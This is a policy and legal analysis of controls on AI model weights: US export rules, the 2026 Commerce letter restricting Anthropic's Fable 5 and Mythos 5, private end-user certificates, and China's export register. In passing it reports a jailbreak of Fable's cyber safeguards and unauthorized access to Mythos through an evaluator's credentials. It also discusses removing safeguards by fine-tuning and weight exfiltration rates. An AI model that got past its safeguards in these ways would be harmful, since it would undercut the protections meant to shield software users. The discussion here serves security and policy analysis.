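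An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions lists. It also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to its systems, and how much computing each use would need. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application and considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe use. The applicant's statements were treated as remaining in effect, so it had to report any important change promptly, whereas a company signs the British form only once.

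An approved operator could not transfer the chips to anyone else, even within the same country, without separate permission. It could move them only between its own approved sites. BIS could also forbid it to sell large amounts of computing power to companies or countries of concern, because a customer can use a chip remotely without possessing it. The operator had to send BIS an inventory twice a year, along with a list of its customers and what they were doing with the chips. US officials could inspect the records on site.

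BIS made the scheme more elaborate in January 2025 by creating two types of approval, one that let operators from close allies work in many countries and one that covered a single country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The conditions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, required an accredited outside assessor to attest to each operator's security every year and made the operator responsible for ensuring that American technology wasn't used for censorship or arbitrary surveillance. A model licence can ban the same uses, but the BIS scheme also required the operator to monitor its customers, and an operator that failed to do so could lose its chip supply.

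Operators from countries that were not close US allies could get the single-country approval only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and they could lose it if either government ended that arrangement. Under the older part of the scheme, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew approval from chip plants in China.

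In November 2026 BIS removed the data-centre scheme and the January 2025 control on model weights. The general scheme for China and India remains, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how, for data centres, BIS now relies more on chip suppliers, which must ask about a data centre's customers.

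The old scheme suited chips because inspectors can count them. If an operator reported 10,000 chips and inspectors found only 9,000, officials would know that something was wrong. Inspectors can't detect the transfer of a model this way, because copying it leaves the original in place.

### Project Glasswing and the wrong users

Anthropic avoids some of this problem by keeping its most sensitive models on hosted systems and choosing who may use them. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in every major browser and operating system. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, rather than to the public, so that they could fix their own software first.

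The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model raises AI security concerns* reports that Project Glasswing began with 12 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, and then added 40 organisations. Anthropic backed it with $100 million in usage credits. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, when Anthropic was widening the project again. Mozilla's chief technology officer said that Mythos had found 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

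The declared use is much narrower than on most certificates, because the partners are supposed to examine software to protect it. A partner's request to scan its own browser is also easier to judge than a stranger's request to scan the same one. But the restriction disadvantages everyone outside the group. A small software company, for example, has to wait for its suppliers to publish repairs and cannot search its own code with the same tool. This seems reasonable for a few months, while the partners repair software that billions of people use. A permanent restriction would be harder to defend, particularly once other models could do the same work.

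Outsiders gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the project. Bloomberg, as quoted in TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*, reported that they belonged to a private group interested in unreleased AI models and had kept using Mythos regularly. The group relied on the expertise of a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for another company, and used information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment start-up. The group said it only wanted to test the model, and there is no report that it attacked anyone.

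The Sociable attributes the failure to poor access controls in a supplier's systems. Anthropic's choice of Apple or Microsoft as a partner did not affect who could get in through a company that evaluated models. An ordinary end-user certificate could leave the same gap. The British form, for example, makes it optional for an end user to describe its subcontractors and the other people who will have access. For a model, anyone with a working login is in practice an end user, so the list of approved users should include suppliers, evaluators and their staff.

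Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", so it may have learned of the problem from journalists. It also said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier's environment. If the access was confined to that environment, Anthropic could end it by closing one route. Meta could not do this when its first Llama model leaked, because the researchers it had approved held the weights.

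### A certificate for private weights

A developer that supplies weights privately could write its own certificate, borrowing from the British form and the American data-centre conditions. The bank would sign first, then the contractor and the Singapore affiliate would each sign a copy addressed to the developer before receiving anything. Every approved recipient would then have made a direct promise to the developer, which would avoid the privity problem for those recipients.

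The certificate would first identify the file by its hash, a fixed-length number calculated from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method has 2^256 possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one. An inspector can calculate the hash of a file on the bank's machines and confirm that it is the file the developer delivered. But changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash, so this test cannot identify a fine-tuned or compressed copy.

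Next, the bank would list every machine allowed to hold the file, by serial number and address. The January 2025 conditions required covered weights to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. They also required a limit on how much information could leave through each connection to the model. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months had to be a narrow, closely reviewed API.

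At roughly 100 kilobytes a second, a file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take about six months to copy out. That rate is about 25,000 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes to a token, and a busy public service could easily exceed it. A tool that drafts loan reports for a bank's own staff should need far less, and capping its output at 5 kilobytes a second would stretch the theft to almost ten years. But the cap would not stop an employee who could remove the disk.

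The bank would therefore also name the staff who could touch the machines or log in to them as administrators, and promise to update the list before anyone new got access. The data-centre conditions required a programme to detect insider threats and background checks on people with unescorted access. The bank need not name people who only type questions into the loan-report tool, as long as they cannot reach the file.

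The certificate would state who may fine-tune the model, with what data and for what purpose. The January 2025 conditions capped fine-tuning at 25% of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that allows 2.5 × 10^25 operations of further training, which is a very large amount. The cap would not prevent fine-tuning that removes safeguards, because that takes little computing. A limit on purpose is harder to measure but closer to what the developer cares about.

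The same difficulty affects derivative models. Under the January 2025 rule, according to Perkins Coie, a closed model built from an open-weight one became controlled only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the total. That threshold made sense for deciding when a company had added enough to an open-weight model to justify controls, but a private certificate should not have one. It should treat every fine-tuned, compressed or merged version as the original item, and require the bank to register each version's hash when it makes that version. It should also state whether the bank may train other models on the outputs.

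The bank would promise not to give the file, any version of it or remote access to anyone, including its own affiliates and companies in the same city, without the developer's written consent. The promise would also have to rule out publication. The January 2025 conditions expressly did not restrict the "intentional publication of model weights", presumably to protect developers who wanted to release their own models. If a private certificate copied that exemption without this context, the recipient could post the developer's model online.

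The bank would have to report a missing copy at once. The data-centre conditions allowed 30 days to report chips lost in transit, but someone could copy a model thousands of times in that period. When the contract ended, the bank would delete every registered version and backup, and an official would sign for the deletion. Mistral's terms already require something similar.

An inspector could verify part of each promise.

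| Statement | What an inspector could check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This is the file supplied | Its hash | That nobody made an altered copy |
| It runs only on these machines | Serial numbers, contents and outgoing traffic | That no unlisted machine holds a copy |
| Only these staff have access | Login records and door records | That staff do not share passwords |
| Fine-tuning serves the agreed purpose | Data and logs from the declared training | That nobody trained a copy elsewhere |
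| The bank has registered all derivatives | The hash of each registered version | That no unregistered version exists |
| No third party has access | Contracts and user accounts | That nobody carried the file out |
| The bank has deleted everything | The listed disks and backups | That no other copy survives |

Inspectors can confirm that a copy is where it should be, but they cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. More frequent visits would not solve this. In its guidance on dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement accepts that even regular on-site checks cannot guarantee permanent safeguards, and concludes that their benefit is to inform later licensing decisions. Mistral's audit comes with ten business days' notice, which would also give a dishonest customer plenty of time to remove evidence of misuse.

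The certificate would be most useful once someone had found a stray copy. If the file turned up on a machine not on the list, the developer would not need to argue about the bank's intent or whether the use was harmful. The bank's signature would also be good evidence that it knew the file was confidential, which matters in a trade secret case. A bank that has to name machines and people will probably also keep fewer copies, because each one means more paperwork.

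Inspections abroad may also need a government's permission. Under Article 38 of the Chinese regulation, a company in China cannot accept, or promise to accept, an export-control inspection by a foreign government without the commerce ministry's consent. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to 3 million yuan, and in the worst cases the ministry can order the company to suspend operations. The article covers requests from foreign governments, so an auditor hired by the developer might still be able to visit. If the developer's government required the audit as a condition of an export licence, the Chinese company would be wise to ask the ministry first.

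## United States export licences for AI models

A certificate binds only the people who sign it, but the US government can forbid a transfer even if everyone involved has agreed to it. Its main power to do so comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something else. BIS has mostly applied the regulations to physical goods such as chips and chipmaking machines. The government has twice tried to control advanced AI models themselves, through a general rule on weights in January 2025 and a letter about two Anthropic models in June 2026.

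### How a company exports a file

If the hypothetical developer's weights are subject to the regulations, the United States claims legal authority over the export to London, the transfer to the contractor and the re-export to Singapore, even though the developer takes part only in the export.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 case, explains that a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies incorporated outside the United States. If a San Francisco developer gave controlled weights to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, it would need the same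 licence as for sending the weights to Canada.

Much then depends on what counts as a "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one, because the person has not learned the underlying technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't read. Weights are hard to classify under these rules because people can't read them either, but anyone who holds them can run the whole model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, treats weights as the technology itself and so the easiest part of a model for export law to cover.

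The regulations exclude published technology and software, which roughly means anything the owner has made public without limiting further distribution. Open weights usually fall under this exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers models under a licence like Meta's, which lets people pass the weights on but withholds rights from some users, though BIS has not treated such models as controlled.

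For years BIS also held that using software on someone else's computer was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies have based their plans on this position for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

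### Weights on the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first added model weights to its control list in January 2025, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology), covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

BIS chose to control weights because a model's design is often public or fairly easy to work out, while training new weights is expensive. It also worried about theft and indirect purchases. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and BIS expected them to get weights the same way. It therefore required a licence for any recipient in any country, including allies. Officials would judge each application on the destination, the model's performance and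 the security measures the recipient had promised.

An exception spared most companies in allied countries from applying for a licence. It covered recipients in 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, as long as their ultimate parent company was also based in one of them. The exporter had to tell the recipient how BIS classified the weights, so a recipient that passed them on could not easily claim not to know the classification. The London bank would have qualified, and so would its contractor, unless the contractor had, for example, an Indian parent. The Singapore affiliate would not have qualified, despite its London parent, because Singapore was not on the list.

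The rule also applied to some weights that no American company had ever handled. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain things made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS extended this principle to the newly controlled weights worldwide. The rule could therefore cover a transfer between two companies in China. It is hard to see how BIS would have learned of such a transfer, but it could have punished the company responsible by cutting off its supply of chips.

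Because open weights were exempt, a developer could escape the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS also placed no new restrictions on apps and APIs. It said that controlling where weights are stored would let people everywhere keep using even the most advanced models. This approach did not address distillation, but it avoided the question of whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

No company ever had to comply with the rule. It took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but the compliance date for most of it was May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". BIS removed it eighteen months later through a new rule on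 remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a much faster tool, the is-informed letter. BIS can privately tell one company that specified transfers now need a licence, and the requirement applies as soon as the company is told, without public comment beforehand. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China.

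The letter concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was for general users and had protections to block certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic had lifted some of those protections in Mythos, which it gave to fewer customers. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United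 States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest account of the government's concern. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after Anthropic refused.

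Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government had known about these flaws before Fable's release and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find them. The two accounts differ on how much damage the jailbreak could do, and outsiders could not judge this without seeing the jailbreak. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities, which fits Anthropic's account better. However, officials may have thought that only Fable had a demonstrated bypass that its developer would not fix.

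### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not prohibit American customers from using either model, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone that evening because it could not quickly tell which customers were American. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card gives a billing country, but neither shows citizenship. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one login for a company's software may serve hundreds of people whom Anthropic has never dealt with.

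Customers would have had similar trouble sorting their own users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to look for internal tools, automated agents and sales systems that sent requests to the models, because a foreign employee might be using Fable through one of them without knowing it. Some systems switch to a developer's newest model automatically. The firm also advised companies to check who could use each tool, including contractors and affiliates, and to record when they cut off access.

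The Commerce Department loosened the order on June 26. A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Because the government approved whole organisations, no one had to check each user's nationality, which had been the impractical part of the first letter.

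The second letter did not mention Fable, so Fable stayed unavailable while some customers regained access to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model, since they knew the approved partners but could not know Fable's users. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

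Another AI developer said on June 26 that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for future releases. An executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary cooperation of this kind, but two weeks after Anthropic's letter, a developer would have known what could happen if it refused.

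### The objections

Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that if the government recalled every company's models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop. This is plausible, because testers find some way round the safeguards of most models. Anthropic didn't object to government power over releases in general, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government issued this order in a private letter that gave no reasons, without an outside assessment or those protections.

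Other critics thought the order would damage American security. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control covering Anthropic's foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. That restriction lasted two weeks. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories for China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while barring people in Britain from American models.

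Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court. When the order came out, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the Pentagon's earlier decision to drop the company. His remarks show hostility, but they don't show that hostility caused the order. The Commerce Department's quick reversal is some evidence against a plan to keep Anthropic's models off the market.

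Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had less sympathy for Anthropic. He said a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. But he noted that past attempts to control software exports had mostly failed, including American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued over the letter, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Part of its development team works in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion called the harm "immediate,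 irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. The accusation matters because the act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on court review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore usually has to show that the department went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it was unreasonable or gave poor reasons.

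The court never decided that issue. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). Future short orders could also end before a judge reaches the main question, though a company may already have lost weeks of business.

### Whether using a model is an export

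The letter relied on two provisions, and neither obviously covers the use of a hosted model. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An advanced AI model could well be such a technology, but the section applies only if the controlled item is technology in the legal sense and someone is exporting it.

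According to the Mayer Brown commentary on Mondaq, the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The 2025 rule controlled weights and did not specify whether a whole model was technology. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. This objection would probably not protect a developer that sent its weights abroad. Weights contain much of what someone needs to run or reproduce a model, so a better-drafted control could cover them.

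The letter's other basis, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter went further and restricted every foreign person. The government could defend the wider ban by citing the false accounts and resellers that Anthropic itself had reported, since a ban on Chinese users alone would depend on knowing who they were. But a reseller can also register under an American's name, so the wider ban would have excluded honest foreigners without keeping out those who hid their identity.

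Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, are the strongest evidence against treating access as an export. According to Mondaq, all three take the position that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. They were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. A clerk in Singapore who asks Fable for a loan summary receives the summary but not the model's weights, design or code, so on the opinions' reasoning Anthropic exports at most the summary.

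BIS wrote those opinions about ordinary cloud computing, and advisory opinions don't have the force of a statute. The department could argue that a frontier model is different because users can distil it. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The distillation argument also applies much better to a laboratory that collects millions of answers than to the clerk in Singapore, and the letter did not distinguish between them.

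A narrower theory would focus on the model's answers. If Fable wrote working code for breaking into a computer system, that code might be controlled information under the regulations, and Anthropic would certainly have released it to the user. Rozenshtein thinks this reading is arguable. But it would not cover a loan summary, so the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The letter also named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs.

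Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might count as published software because so many people could use it, which would give Anthropic a possible defence. That seems doubtful, since the public could ask Fable questions but nobody could download it. The same fact helps Anthropic on the main issue, because if letting people use Fable did not disclose the model to the public, it probably did not release the technology to each foreign user either.

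The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could issue licences for remote access and impose penalties for violations. The bill's sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a companion bill, but the act had not become law by mid-November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

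An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes vote for things that the law already allows. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority, and that lobbying is stronger evidence. Even if the bill passed, BIS would need to make the model a controlled item, by listing it or sending another letter.

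The Treasury Department already uses sanctions law to ban some cloud services to Russia, but this may not be a better route for controlling AI models. The statute behind those sanctions bars the president from controlling "informational materials", a term that could well cover a chatbot and its answers. Legion raised this argument too.

Current law probably lets the government require a licence to send closed weights abroad, but probably does not let it treat every use of a hosted model as an export. A court could disagree, especially if the government limited the licence requirement to users it could link to foreign military intelligence. A developer that receives a letter imposing such a requirement will probably comply anyway, because it risks criminal penalties if it misreads the law.

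### Controls in December 2026

The control list no longer has an entry specific to AI model weights, and the department has withdrawn its order to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on access to chips and servers, not on the use of models. Under older controls, a company may still need a licence for closed weights that are subject to the regulations if it knows they are going to a weapons programme, a military-intelligence service in a listed country or a company on the Entity List. Separate sanctions restrict dealings with countries such as Iran.

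The table applies these rules to the London bank, assuming a closed model above the 2025 threshold and no prohibited user. The third column shows a hypothetical case in which whoever makes each transfer has received a letter from BIS worded like the one sent to Anthropic, because such a letter binds only the company that receives it.

| Event | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Letter like Anthropic's | December 2026 |
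|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sends weights to the bank in London | Exception for allies | Licence needed | No licence |
| Bank gives its London contractor a copy | Exception, unless the contractor's parent is outside the allied group | Licence needed | No licence |
| Bank sends a copy to Singapore | Outside the exception for allies | Licence needed | No licence |
| Singapore staff question a copy running in London | No new restriction | Licence needed, if access is an export | No licence |

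The last column could change quickly. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could list dangerous models under 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification. Developers would at least learn from a published entry which abilities worry the government. BIS can also send another is-informed letter at any time. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic announced it. But these letters are confidential, so another developer could be under a similar order without outsiders knowing.

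## Duties to notify and register transfers

In December 2026 the London bank could pass its model to the contractor and to Singapore without an American export licence, as long as no prohibited user was involved. Some contracts and governments require the parties to report such transfers. A duty to notify requires someone to provide certain information, usually by a deadline, but not to wait for permission, so it is much less burdensome than applying for a licence. The transfer normally goes ahead whatever the notice contains. The duty's effect therefore depends on who receives the notice and whether they can still act on it.

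### Notice to the developer

Developers of open-weight models rarely learn who has passed their models on. Moonshot, for example, requires anyone who redistributes Kimi K3 to include the licence text, but not to notify the company. It can identify large hosts, because they must sign an agreement with it before any commercial use. A duty to report every copy would produce more notices than anyone could use. If one in a thousand of the billion or more downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models led to an onward transfer that was honestly reported, Alibaba would receive at least a million notices and have little idea which ones mattered.

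Hugging Face's field for naming a base model is something like a voluntary version of this duty, because it lets the original developer find derivatives. Fewer than 30% of models have it filled in. The share among derivatives is higher, since some of the other models are original and have no base to name, but many people leave the field blank, and there is no penalty for doing so.

Notice works better when a developer supplies weights privately, because there are few recipients and each has signed a contract. Mistral's customers must report a leak at once. A developer that hears within hours can send takedown requests while few copies exist, and it has a better chance of persuading a court that the weights are still secret. A customer that doesn't report a leak breaks its contract, but the developer will find out only if a copy turns up and its hidden mark identifies that customer. Customers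 also have a reason not to report, since doing so usually means admitting to a breach. A contract could reduce this problem by capping what a customer owes if it reports promptly.

A developer might also ask for advance notice of transfers. Suppose the London bank must give a week's notice before it sends the model to its contractor. The notice will not stop the transfer unless the contract lets the developer refuse. But the developer can use the week to tell the contractor in writing that the model is confidential and on what terms the bank holds it. The contractor could not then say it didn't know, which matters because claims over trade secrets and interference with a contract often depend on what the defendant knew.

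### Notice to the next recipient

Export officials also use notices to prevent later claims of ignorance. The American *AI Diffusion Rule*, which BIS issued in January 2025, warned that a cloud company might be aiding and abetting a violation if it rented computers to a foreign company that trained a controlled model on them and then exported it without a licence. The rule said the cloud company should therefore ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for the licence itself or tell the customer to get one before exporting. BIS never enforced the rule, but it has since put a similar duty on suppliers of chips.

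That duty is part of section 744.24 of the American export regulations, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and other listed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

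The supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use needs authorisation, and must obtain evidence that the recipient checks its own customers. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve European companies, and a year later a Chinese-owned company asks to rent most of them. The supplier may never learn of the new customer, but the data centre's operator has been warned, so it can't easily argue that the original sale covered the new use. If the supplier gave no warning, it has broken the rule, and the operator has a more believable excuse.

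The amount of computing that triggers the licence is more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA gives the figure as about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by putting 400 chips in Norway and another 400 in Iceland on the same network.

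A Chinese company renting computing power just under the threshold would have too little to train a leading model. Even at full speed, which no real training run sustains, 760 H100s would need more than four years to complete 10^26 operations, the American rule's old threshold for controlled weights. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips can hold one copy, although a busy service would need more. The company could therefore keep dozens of copies running.

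Section 744.24 controls computing power, not models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule introducing it also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, with an exception for some American-linked companies. The bank's Singapore affiliate may receive the model without an American licence, but a supplier will probably need a licence to send it new American chips to run the model on.

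Operators of data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence. If they don't, they face restrictions on future chip supplies. In effect they have to report themselves, and an operator that plans to buy more American chips has much more reason to do so than one that already has all the chips it wants. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 18, so the details may change.

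### China's register

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export China would ban or restrict. Although the list was not final, the ministries ordered exporters to register any export of the listed technologies starting that day. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a commentary by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, stresses that companies must distinguish this registration duty, already in force, from the proposed restrictions.

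An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses technology in China for use abroad. The law firm gives the licensing of model weights as an example. A change in the technology's owner or "actual controller" to a foreign party also requires registration, and the commerce ministry can later specify more situations that do. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by October 16, so a developer that had delivered one model to a foreign customer and still owed it a second would probably have to register.

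The trigger on control seems to respond to the case of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore (ChinaTalk, 2026). Meta signed a deal to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The trigger would apply export rules to such a sale even after the company had moved. It isn't clear, however, who counts as an actual controller. Chinese company law uses the term for someone who can direct a company's conduct in practice, but National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the announcement does not adopt that definition. A foreign investor's purchase of a minority stake without control would not by itself trigger registration.

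Exporters register online. They identify themselves and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The form also has a space for exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may be for open releases and for sharing within a corporate group.

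Registration does not require approval, so the exporter does not have to wait for an answer. The exporter also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. If the company files early enough, an official who sees an alarming entry could still contact it before the weights leave China. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with an interim register, and thinks the government wants better data before it decides what to license. That seems the most likely explanation, because officials currently have little way of knowing how often Chinese companies license weights abroad or to whom.

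The system has at least not stopped large companies from releasing models. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster that, by October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. If so, the whole process took them at most six days. However, a state broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system runs smoothly, and smaller companies without an export lawyer may find the process slower.

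Individuals could be penalized for ignoring the register. Since September 15, 2026, the Chinese authorities have been able to stop citizens from leaving the country over violations of technology-export rules that may endanger national, industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the person may get no warning and that the regulation does not specify how long a ban can last. Forgetting a filing for an ordinary model would probably not be serious enough for a ban, but an engineer at a leading laboratory who plans to attend a conference abroad would have reason to avoid the risk.

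### What the draft list covers

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17 others. The six include models that companies offer as a service after training them on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and certain techniques for generating malicious code with AI.

The entry that matters most to developers covers the core technology of large models, meaning the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for faster training and use. A developer would need a licence to export these if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), or ranked in the global top ten at the time of export.

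The compute figure is the same as in 4E091, the abandoned American control on model weights. No model trained in China would have reached this threshold when the ministries proposed it. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that figure.

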